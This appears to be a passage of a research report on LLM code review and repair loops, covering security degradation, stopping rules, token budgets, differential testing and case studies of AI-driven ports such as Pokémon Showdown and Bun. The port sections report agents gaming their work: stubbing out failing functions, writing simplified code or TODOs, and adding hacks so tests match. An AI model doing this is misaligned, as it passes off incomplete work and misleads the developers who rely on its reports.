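Earlier research on repeated editing mostly counted security flaws. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o edit ten C and Java code samples ten times in a row, with no human checks in between. Static analysis and expert review had found no vulnerabilities in the originals. The prompts asked for faster code, more features, better security or general improvement.

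Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. Vulnerabilities of all kinds rose from an average of 2.1 per sample in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. In one example, the model removed a bounds check in the first round to speed up a memory function, and by the seventh round it had written a memory manager that used memory after freeing it. Even prompts about security added vulnerabilities, though they added the fewest, 38 of 387.

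These samples started with no known defects, so D in the model was zero and the defect count could only stay level or rise. The experiment therefore measures only breakage, and most of its prompts asked for something other than repair. It is good evidence that unchecked edits by a 2024 LLM add flaws, but it doesn't show that flawed code gets worse under review.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models, running 96 sequences of ten edits with each model. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. For newer models, they counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, so those models' figures in the table aren't comparable with GPT-4o's.

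| Model | Sequences that ended with more serious vulnerabilities | Average change in serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 |

The averages show almost no decline for Sonnet 4.5 and a slight improvement for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues emphasise the sequences that got worse, but others must have improved by about as much. The counts come from a static analyser, so they leave out anything its rules don't cover.

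That limitation matters because adding the analyser to the loop seemed to increase the security problems it couldn't detect. When the harness rejected every GPT-5-Nano edit that introduced a detectable vulnerability, no sequence ended with more detectable vulnerabilities than it started with. But a separate reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found that hidden security problems had increased in 20.8% of the sequences, compared with 12.5% without the check. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that validated user input. The database queries still followed a safe pattern, so the analyser reported nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clean scan leads the model to make larger changes. They didn't test this explanation, and the count of hidden problems depends on a model's judgement.

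The breakage rate may also rise with the number of defects already in the code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents write vulnerable code more often when the existing code is insecure. In 76.5% of cases the agents said they had followed another part of the codebase, and in 69.9% they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it. If reviewing agents do the same, an uncorrected error in one function can spread to others during repair, and the floor will be higher than if b were constant.

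### Repairs that change something else

A repair can also remove one defect and create another. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) measured this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. Fixing each one completely required changes in several places. The models made 6,480 attempts, and 1Password excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch.

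Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without other harm. Another 20.1% fixed it but introduced a different defect by wrongly changing how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. If a function counts as correct only when all its behaviour is correct, the repair rate r is therefore 26%.

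The quality of the diagnosis made a large difference. With carefully checked information about the cause and the fix, 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. In a review loop, the reviewer supplies the diagnosis, and models sometimes reject a faulty function for the wrong reason.

Even among the patches that fixed the vulnerability, more than a third only blocked the known route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. A reviewer who tested only the original attack would accept these patches. For a flaw in Spring AI, for example, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input, when the proper fix was to replace the unsafe component that evaluated the input.

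These figures describe hard cases, and 1Password acknowledges that its tool settings and cost limits may have held the agents back. Agents did better on another set of vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of 63, up from 33 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same setting, though it ran each configuration only once. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) suggests a reason for such differences. Repeated rounds helped most when the model could make a small change within one file. When a repair affected several files, later rounds often dealt with its side effects. Most functions in a port probably resemble the easier cases, but shared helpers resemble the harder ones.

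### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to end the review after a round with no new findings. Such a round is weak evidence of correctness, because the defects that survive several rounds are mostly those the reviewer is bad at finding. Suppose the code has 80 easy defects, each with a 90% chance of being found in a given round, and 20 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Suppose also that every defect found is repaired correctly and no repair introduces a new one. The first three rounds find about 73, 8 and 2 defects. The falling counts look like convergence, but about 17 defects remain, and the fourth round has an almost 40% chance of finding none of them.

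The evidence is even weaker if the loop can end after a single approval. Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 recorded runs under different stopping rules. When the model's approval of its own code was enough to stop, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong, compared with 2.4% when the code also had to pass the visible tests. Requiring the tests also reduced the share of runs that ended with an accepted program from nearly all to about 80%.

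The opposite problem is a loop that never ends. Even at the low false rejection rate of 1.8% that Mahmud measured for Claude Haiku 5.5, a reviewer would report about 18 false findings per round in 1,000 correct functions. If the errors were independent, the chance of a round without findings would be about one in 80 million. An even chance of a clean round would require a false rejection rate below 0.07%. Telling the reviewer to find faults will probably raise the rate. The models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested invented bugs even though the prompt for single changes allowed them to answer that there were none.

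Real but minor defects can also keep the loop running. In the essay *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, the programmer Lawson observes that agents will find about as many bugs in a complex system as one asks for. When he had an agent repeatedly review code and fix the issues, it tended to add a special case for each bug until the code became a tangle. Code also degraded in *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Better prompts made the code cleaner at first but didn't stop the degradation. Tangled code is presumably harder to review, which would lower r and raise b in later rounds.

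The Wisconsin workflow stopped its security audits when an audit found no high- or medium-severity issues, or after 20 audits, so minor findings couldn't prolong the process indefinitely. `make` met the first condition after 14 audits. The rule depends on the auditor's severity labels, so a serious defect mislabeled as minor can remain.

Requiring two agents to agree before the loop ends may help, if they don't agree too easily. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent reviewed code and another criticised the review. The loop ended only if both found no flaws on their first pass. Otherwise the main agent edited the code and the review began again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, this method solved 87% of 105 competition problems. A single attempt solved 77%, and having the model criticise and revise its own attempt also solved 77%.

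On real code changes, however, the two agents sometimes agreed without good reason. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic accepted the dismissal. Qiu and Gill then told the critic to either cite code that contradicted a finding or state that it had only a general concern. The reviewer had to cite code to settle any general concern. The F1 score against human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457 to 0.533. Since Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on this benchmark, the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

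The repair-and-breakage model suggests instead stopping when a round breaks about as many functions as it repairs. The reviewer's findings can't show when that happens, because they mix real defects with false alarms and leave out newly broken functions. The harness has to run tests before and after each edit to find out.

Rejecting edits that fail a separate set of tests can limit the damage while the repair loop continues. Gao and colleagues tested a harness that did this and kept the last verified version of the program. Of 135 programs that started out correct, the ordinary loop broke 13 and the protected loop broke none. The 13 breakages came from only three tasks, so this difference could be due to chance. The protected loop also repaired fewer of the programs that started out wrong, 93 instead of 100.

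Reversals are easy to detect without tests. A harness that stores every version of a function can check whether an edit restores an earlier one, as happened with the negative limit in `grep`. It can then stop further edits and pass the function to a person with both explanations. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a more general check that detects lack of progress, as well as a budget limit and named end states that never count an error as success. It offers these as design advice, without empirical claims. A budget limit guarantees that the loop ends, but the end state should record that the budget ran out so that nobody assumes the last round found no problems.

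## How the token budget affects what is found and missed

If one pass through 1,000 functions takes two million tokens and a developer can pay for eight million, the agent could think longer about each function, read more of the surrounding code, or make four passes. Other models could do some of the passes, or the agent could check its findings before it edits anything. These options reduce different errors, so a review can use four times the tokens and still miss the same defects as a single pass.

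| Use of the extra tokens | Errors it can reduce | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning per function | Skipped steps and cases the model didn't consider | Errors from false beliefs, or from facts elsewhere in the codebase |
| More surrounding code | Wrong verdicts that depend on callers or helpers | Careless reasoning about code already in view |
| More passes by one model | Misses of defects the model finds only sometimes | Misses of defects it never recognises |
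| Passes by other models | Misses specific to the first model | Misses common to all the models |
| Checking each finding | False rejections and the repairs they lead to | Every defect that no reviewer reported |

### OpenAI's budget study

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied how many tokens OpenAI's code reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could use. They tested it on issues from OpenAI's own codebase that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the high-severity issues with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. Extra tokens mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. Recall was lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex-written code as the budget shrank.

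The test counted only issues that people had already identified, so missing a defect nobody had noticed didn't lower the reviewer's recall. The test also couldn't show whether new findings at higher budgets were correct. The selection of issues probably makes the low budgets look more effective than they are, because an earlier model had already found every issue in the set, and defects that such models rarely find are missing.

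OpenAI reports that its reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code from its own underlying model, though they acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests may differ. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, and none of these figures measures missed defects.

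OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. By its reasoning, a finding is worth reporting if

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking it + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, if catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5, a finding is worth reporting when it has more than a 23% chance of being correct. If a false alarm instead leads an agent to break a working function, wasting 60 minutes rather than 5, the threshold rises to 58%. Using tokens only to reduce false alarms can therefore be worthwhile when the agent tries to fix everything it flags.

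### When checking costs less than writing

Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) uses "verification asymmetry" to mean that checking a solution is often easier than producing it. Whoever ports the healing function has to choose the number types, the rounding and how to handle missing values, but a reviewer can reject the port by testing a single input, a fraction of zero.

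That advantage applies mainly to rejecting code. To accept a function, a reviewer has to rule out every relevant failure, so stopping after a few checks saves tokens but raises the risk of accepting faulty code.

Checking code also loses its advantage over writing it when the reviewer first has to reconstruct the specification. If nobody wrote down the rules for a function that calculates the tax on an order, the reviewer has to infer them from callers, database fields and documents before it can judge the code, and that is much of the work of writing the function. A port takes less work to check because the original program provides the expected output for any input.

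Frequent checks can also cost more than the work they check. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents that verified every step themselves cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as agents without a verifier, partly because they generated alternative steps for the verifier to compare. With a small local model as the verifier, they still cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much. Verification can offset some of the extra cost by preventing detours, but if each step costs three times as much, a run must be two-thirds shorter to break even. The largest reductions the paper reports are 17% and 19%.

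### Longer reasoning and more surrounding code

OpenAI's test set contained only bugs that a reviewer had already found. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories in January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Models searched the January 2025 code for bugs in 740 separate passes, each covering a small group of files. The table shows two models at different reasoning settings, with the cost of reviewing all 20 repositories.

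| Model and setting | Recall | Precision | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 6.5% | 2,027 | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2,774 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 13.0% | 6.9% | 5,017 | $55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 11.4% | 7.5% | 3,903 | $276 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 16.9% | 6.7% | 6,675 | $678 |
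| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |

Luna's recall roughly tripled when its cost rose sixteenfold. At its highest setting, Luna found slightly more than Sol did at medium effort, for a fifth of the price. Precision, which counts a finding as correct only if it matches a maintainer's fix, barely changed. However, a panel of models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real bugs.

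Extra reasoning raised recall here, while in OpenAI's study it mostly reduced false alarms, probably because the test sets differed. A review with a small token budget can find many bugs that a similar reviewer has found before, which leaves little for a larger budget to add. OpenAI had also trained its reviewer to hold back doubtful findings.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help. Earlier results showed this for Claude Haiku 5.5 on circuit modules and for Claude Sonnet 4's leniency towards its own code. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of debugging distributed systems, models that used more tokens than others also did not reliably find more of the code responsible for a failure.

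Paina and colleagues also varied how the model received the code. When a single session had to audit a whole repository, Claude Sonnet 5 found 0.6% of the bugs, at a total cost of $94. Dividing the files among the 740 passes raised recall to 5.3% and the cost to $487. The researchers then added a description of the project, the full text of the files, excerpts from their callers and helpers, and detailed instructions to each prompt. Recall rose to 7.9% and the cost fell to $421, presumably because the agent had less to search for, but precision fell from 8.0% to 5.8%. Because the instructions changed along with the context, the gain in recall can't be credited to the surrounding code alone.

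### Repeated passes

If each pass finds half the defects and the passes are independent, k passes find a share of 1 − 0.5^k, which is 94% for four passes. But suppose that 30% of the defects are invisible to the model on every pass. To find half of all the defects, each pass must then find five-sevenths of the visible ones, and after k passes the share found is

0.7 × (1 − (2/7)^k)

Four passes find about 70%, and further passes add almost nothing. The table is also based on the illustrative assumption that each pass wrongly flags a random 5% of the correct functions.

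| Passes | Found, if passes are independent | Found, if 30% are invisible | Correct functions flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 70% | 19% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 70% | 34% |

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how recall grows with repeated readings of 110 wrong solutions to short Python tasks. Each solution had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight. Eight independent readings with the same recall would have flagged about 60%. Over the eight readings, the model also flagged 16.0% of a sample of correct solutions.

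Across forty readings, six model families never flagged 32 of the 110 wrong solutions (29%), which is close to the invisible share in the illustration. The cause may lie in the written tasks rather than the models. Two models that examined the 32 cases agreed that in 25 of them the task didn't settle what the hidden tests expected, a gap that a larger token budget can't fill.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect than seven more readings. Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover. In a single reading, the reviewer then flagged 25 of 56 wrong solutions, up from 10. Flags on correct solutions may also have risen, by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, though the uncertainty range includes no change. A flag doesn't mean the reviewer identified the actual defect. An AI agent, Claude, designed and ran these studies under Dong's direction,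 and no person rated any of the findings.

Repetition also brought smaller gains than independence would predict in whole repositories. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs in an average run and 26.7% in five runs combined, compared with the 58% that independent runs would give. Paina and colleagues found that each run reports a stable core of findings and a changing set of rare ones. In the statistical model that fits their data best, the number of distinct findings after many runs grows in proportion to

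r^σ

where r is the number of runs and σ is between 0.26 and 0.29. Doubling the number of runs then adds about 20% more findings, without limit. A codebase has only a finite number of bugs, so if the trend continues, the new findings must eventually be mostly false. If there are U real bugs and the runs have produced K distinct findings, at least 1 − U/K of the findings are wrong.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) shows another limit, which is that a single run reports only some of the flaws that repeated runs report. In the paper's system, a program selects places in the code that may contain security flaws, and a model then judges each one. In ten identical runs on Pillow, an image library for Python, GPT-5 mini judged the same 8,115 places and reported between 125 and 147 flaws per run. It reported 243 different flaws altogether, but only 56 appeared in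 all ten runs. On average, three runs covered 76% of the 243 and five covered 86%.

The researchers chose an old version of Pillow in which people later found 21 vulnerabilities. Only five were in the places the model judged, so repeating the run could not have found the other 16. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

Running a cheap model several times can still be better value than running an expensive one once. A GPT-5 mini run cost about $161 and a GPT-5.5 run about $900, so five GPT-5 mini runs cost slightly less than one GPT-5.5 run, and ten cost more. One GPT-5 mini run covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported, and all ten together covered at least 97%. Wu and colleagues did not confirm the additional findings by running the code, so these percentages measure coverage of reported flaws rather than real ones.

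Models tend to miss the same defects, so adding other models helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Another model found a bug in the *PROBE* repositories 87% of the time when all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had found it, but only 5% of the time when all nine had missed it. A second reviewer may also fail to improve the final code. In Qiu and Gill's tests on competition problems, 77% of the programs were correct after feedback from one separate reviewer and 75% after feedback from two, a difference within the noise.

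### Voting on findings

A developer can also use repeated passes to remove doubtful findings. In the same illustration of 1,000 functions, 100 are wrong, and the model cannot detect 30 of those. Keeping every function flagged in any of four passes gives about 70 real defects and 167 false alarms. Keeping only functions flagged at least twice gives about 65 real defects and 13 false alarms, which raises precision from 29% to 84%.

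Voting across passes works only if false alarms vary from pass to pass. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found that, over five identical security scans, 85% of the model findings that matched Snyk's own scanner appeared every time. Only 14% of the unmatched findings appeared in all five scans, and half appeared just once. Some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws that the scanner missed, in which case a vote would discard them.

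The gain was smaller in *PROBE*, where keeping only the findings that all ten Luna runs reported raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%. Voting didn't help the models Mahmud tested, which rarely changed their verdicts.

*SWR-Bench* (2025) ran a reviewer several times on the same code change, then used one more model call to merge the reports instead of counting votes. This improved recall more than precision.

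### OpenCodeReview

Another way to save tokens is to restrict what the reviewer can do. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, describe a system from Alibaba that reviews pull requests in three stages:

1. Fixed rules select the files and the criteria for each one. The harness starts a separate agent for every selected file.
2. Each agent reads the changes and can search the repository with a few tools that return limited output. For example, it can read at most 500 lines at a time. By default, it stops after 30 rounds.
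3. A separate model call sees only the changes and the agent's comments. It deletes any comment that the changes contradict, and it can't add new ones.

The filter would delete a comment claiming that the Rust healing function doesn't handle a missing fraction, because the changed line contains `unwrap_or(0.5)`. It would keep a comment claiming that some caller passes zero, because the agent may have seen that caller in another file.

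Li and colleagues compared the system with the review commands in Claude Code and Codex on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 known issues. The table shows three of the six models they tested.

| Model | Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Tokens per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 20.0% | 33.9% | 385,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 28.9% | 7.2% | 5,664,000 |
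| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 11.7% | 37.8% | 352,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 12.7% | 15.9% | 2,062,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 15.5% | 32.1% | 422,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 4.9% | 27.8% | 525,000 |

OpenCodeReview had the best F1 score with every model and used far fewer tokens than Claude Code. But Claude Code found more of the known issues in all five comparisons between the two. With Opus 4.6, it found 134 more, using about 7.9 million extra tokens for each, while OpenCodeReview averaged about 256,000 tokens per issue found. Claude Code also made nearly 5,000 more comments that matched no known issue, though some of those may have been correct.

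The lower recall could come from the restricted search, the filter or both. Li and colleagues say the filter preserves recall, but they didn't run the system without it. They also didn't test whether several OpenCodeReview runs would together find more than a single Claude Code run does. With Opus 4.6, about 14 OpenCodeReview runs would cost the same as one Claude Code run.

The fixed rules also leave known gaps because they exclude test fixtures, generated code and any file whose changes would fill more than 80% of the model's context window.

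### Dividing the budget between functions

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 pull requests written by agents. With every model tested, reviewing and fixing a pull request took more tokens per changed line when the existing code scored poorly on CodeHealth, a measure of maintainability. Giving every function the same token budget can therefore leave too little to review the code that is hardest to maintain.

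Disagreement between passes can show where more tokens might change the result. In the ten Pillow runs, only 6.3% of the places received both a "buggy" and a "false positive" verdict, so most repeated judgements confirmed earlier ones. A harness could run two cheap passes over every function and send the functions with conflicting verdicts to a stronger model. If 10% of functions went to a model that costs five times as much per function, the review would cost 2.5 times as much as one cheap pass, whereas ten cheap passes would cost ten times as much.

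Rechecking only the functions on which two passes disagree will not catch defects that both passes miss, so some of the budget should go to functions on which they agree. The conflicting verdicts in Pillow were concentrated in 153 of the 1,345 batches, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together. Wu and colleagues recommend small batches for this reason.

Spending the remaining tokens on more revisions is riskier than generating several programs and choosing the best. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), repeated self-revision with a budget of 16 calls lowered the share of correct programs in one group of models from 96.4% to 88.5%. Choosing the best of several programs gave 97.7% with the same budget.

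## Comparing reviewed code with a reference implementation

A developer who is porting a program can have a model read the new code and can also test it against the original, which still runs. This is called differential testing, and it involves giving two programs the same inputs and comparing what they do. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if two programs that should behave alike produce different outputs, at least one of them has a bug, while agreement only suggests that both are right. In a port, the reference implementation defines correct behaviour, so a difference counts as an error in the port.

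### From a difference to a faulty function

Both programs have to start from the same state and receive the same inputs. If they use random numbers, they also need the same generator and the same seed, the number from which the generator computes its whole sequence. For a game simulator, a script could work like this:

```
for each seed:
    generate two teams and a list of actions from the seed
    run the battle in the original and log every step
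    run the battle in the port and log every step
    report the first line where the two logs differ
```

A hypothetical battle shows why the script logs every step. A Pokémon has 40 of its maximum 100 hit points left when an effect heals it with the healing fraction set to zero. The JavaScript healing function treats zero as a missing value and restores 50 points, while the faulty Rust port restores none.

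| Step | Event | Hit points in JavaScript | Hit points in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attack does 35 damage | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | An effect heals by a fraction of zero | 90 | 40 |
| 3 | An attack does 45 damage | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | The battle continues | The Pokémon attacks | A replacement enters |

From step 4 on, the two programs draw random numbers for different purposes, so almost every later line differs and the end of the log is little help in finding the fault. The first difference points to the functions that ran between steps 1 and 2. If the script compared only the winners, it would miss the error whenever both programs had the same winner.

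The function that ran just before the first difference isn't always the faulty one, because an earlier function may have stored a wrong value that isn't in the log. In that case, the developer has to log more. After each repair, the script should rerun the earlier battles as well, in case the repair broke something.

Comparing numerical programs also requires a rule for how much their outputs may differ. *Kaizen* (2026) describes a system for testing programs that LLMs have translated from CUDA, Nvidia's platform for graphics processors, to OpenMP. The system runs both versions on generated inputs and uses an adjustable measure of error to allow for floating-point rounding. The limit must be strict enough to catch real errors without flagging harmless rounding.

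### The Pokémon Showdown port

The January 2026 Rust port of Pokémon Showdown shows how much a comparison can find after an agent has gone through the code function by function. The programmer vjeux had never written Rust and left all the coding to Claude Code. The first prompt asked for a line-by-line port. The agent produced thousands of lines that compiled, but it replaced anything complicated with a simplified version. It also defined a Pokémon's move differently in two files, which each compiled but didn't work together.

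To give the agent a clearer target, vjeux had it write a script that copied each JavaScript method into the Rust code as a comment next to its Rust counterpart. The script was necessary because the agent altered the code when copying it directly. The files then grew to more than 10,000 lines, and the agent either refused to open them or read them in imprecise chunks. Results improved greatly after vjeux put each Rust method in its own file.

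The prompt for the overnight runs required the agent to go through a list of methods "one by one, IN ORDER", compare each one with the JavaScript and fix any mismatch, without skipping a method because it was too hard. The agent still often wrote a simplified version or left a "TODO" comment, and it put off difficult tasks for as long as it could. The list became too long to be useful, so vjeux replaced it with a text search for "TODO" and "simplif", which finds only the shortcuts that the agent labelled.

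After most of the code had been ported, vjeux ran the two programs against each other for the first time. The comparison exposed hundreds of errors, which Claude fixed without help over about three weeks. We can't calculate a false acceptance rate from this number, because it includes both errors Claude had overlooked and shortcuts it had taken knowingly, and vjeux doesn't give the number of methods.

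Some errors came from differences between the languages. Functions in the JavaScript code may return an empty string, `undefined`, `null`, zero or an object, and their callers treat each of these differently. The healing function's `||` is an example. Rust's compiler also restricts how code can change objects that refer to each other, which led to workarounds such as copying them. Other errors arose because, when a proper repair meant changing more than one or two files, the agent tended to add a hack that made the failing battle match.

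Progress was slow at first because the agent lost track of its work at every context compaction and wrote new notes and test scripts. At other times it generated many tests but never made their results match the JavaScript. vjeux then had it write one script that printed the random numbers, actions and call stack for one step of a battle, and added instructions for using the script to the project's instruction file. After that, the agent could start every investigation right away.

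The agent worked through the first 100 battles, then 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and finally 2.4 million. Larger batches give some protection against hacks, because a fix tailored to one battle will often fail in others. When vjeux published the account, 80 of the 2.4 million battles, or one in 30,000, still differed.

### What 80 divergent battles measure

The figure of 80 is the number of battles that differed from the reference implementation, not the number of wrong functions. One wrong function could have caused all 80 differences, or each could have a separate cause. A battle may also contain several errors, but the comparison reveals only the first. It also can't detect errors in functions that no battle calls.

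If a piece of code runs in a share q of all battles, the chance that n random battles never run it is

(1 − q)^n

For code used once in a million battles, this gives 0.999999^2,400,000, or about 9%.

| How often the code runs | Chance that 2.4 million battles never run it |
|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 battles | practically zero |
| Once in 1 million | 9% |
| Once in 10 million | 79% |
| Once in 100 million | 98% |

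If 100 functions each ran once in ten million battles, about 79 of them would remain untested. A function can also run without exposing its error. The faulty healing function matches the original in every battle where no caller passes it zero.

The error rate in real games may also differ from one in 30,000, because players choose their teams and moves deliberately and may use combinations that random battles rarely produce. The agent had also been fixing errors found in these same 2.4 million battles, so the rate would probably be higher on new seeds. A coverage tool can list the functions that no battle reached, and the developer can then call those functions in both programs with chosen inputs. The next section covers what one can conclude statistically from a sample without errors.

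### From identical machine code to a few scenarios

The strength of a match depends on what the developer compares and on how many inputs.

| What matches | What the match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The compiled program, byte for byte | Identical behaviour on every input | Whether the original is right, and whether people can read the new source |
| Output on many inputs | Identical behaviour on those inputs, as far as the output records it | All other inputs |
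| Results of a conformance suite | Both programs meet the test authors' expectations | Behaviour that no test checks |
| A few parity scenarios | The same results in those scenarios | Most special cases |

A conformance suite tests whether a program follows a published standard. It can reveal a bug that the port shares with the original, which comparing the two can't reveal.

In matching decompilation, programmers reconstruct a program's source code from its machine code, and the reconstructed code can compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes doing this for *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game. A script picks the easiest remaining function, and Claude writes C code for it, revising the code until it compiles to the original machine code. Another script then builds the whole game and compares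 its checksum with the original's.

As long as the agent doesn't change the check, no wrong function can pass, so its failures are the functions left without a match. Lewis reports 124 of these in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. A near match is weaker evidence than it looks, because an automatic search for small improvements sometimes raised the percentage of matching code by deleting a function call that the original needed. Some exact matches are also hard to read because they use pointer arithmetic where the original programmers probably used arrays.

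A compiler ported to another language can produce the same output as the original, even though the two compilers' own binaries rarely match. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes such a port in the Ladybird browser. The browser's JavaScript engine turns a script into a syntax tree, which represents the script's structure, and then into bytecode, the instructions the engine runs. Kling ported this part from C++ to Rust in about two weeks, directing Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts.

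The Rust version and the original produced identical syntax trees and bytecode in 52,898 tests from test262, the conformance suite for JavaScript, and in 12,461 of the project's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script. Comparing bytecode is stricter than comparing test results, because two different translations of a script can both pass its test. But it covers only the scripts that both versions have processed. The project reported these results itself, and it has made the Rust version the default on all platforms (Ladybird, 2026). Willison (2026) writes in his commentary on the port, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, that the conformance suite and the trusted original make this kind of work much safer.

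Checking that the code matches the reference in a few scenarios is the weakest of these comparisons. In a guide to large code migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes how Mike Krieger of Anthropic Labs ported an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. A script ran seven realistic scenarios in both versions, and agents repaired the port until all seven matched. Claude then designed a larger test suite, ran it four nights in a row and fixed what failed. Anthropic doesn't report how many faults the larger suite found, but describes them as small ones that no list of scenarios would have predicted.

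### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside the browser. In May 2026, its creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote or repaired the code, two others reviewed the changes in separate contexts without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. In Anthropic's guide, a third agent settles disagreements between the two reviewers.

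The reviewers caught serious errors in code that compiled. One function passed memory to a library for later use but freed it immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. As in the Pokémon port, agents also took shortcuts. When the task was to make everything compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment justifying it, and the agents stopped writing stubs within a few hours.

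Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite can test both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests that make 1.4 million checks. The full suite passed on every platform before Sumner merged the port, and he confirmed that the tests were running. By then the agents had used tokens worth about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In the following two months, 19 regressions were found, and the team has fixed them all.

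Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` is a function, so the program always evaluates its argument, but Rust's release builds omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. One such argument contained a call that added a file to a list, so release builds never added the file, and live reloading broke in some projects. Debug builds worked, so a comparison has to use the build that users get.

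The count of 19 includes only regressions that someone noticed, and it comes from Anthropic, whose model did the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs Sumner, and runs Claude Code on Bun. Each outside assessment covers only part of the question.

Prisma (2026), a commercial user of Bun, checked two problems it had met in its own service. In a public test that repeatedly loads a stored file, the old version was using more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. The Rust version's database connections also recovered after a server was paused and restarted, unlike the old version's. These tests show that two known faults were gone, which is all Prisma claims, but not whether other behaviour stayed the same.

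Two days after the merge, michaellady (2026) published a more critical analysis, *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*. It found no step that recorded the Zig version's behaviour and compared it with the Rust version's. The existing tests were the only check, and the developers had adjusted some of them shortly before the merge. Sumner's account suggests an innocent reason for at least one adjustment. A test expected an error on a deeply nested file, but the Rust version uses less memory for nested calls and could read the file. Michaellady's analysis also needs some caution, because AI agents did part of the research and the author has already corrected one wrong claim.

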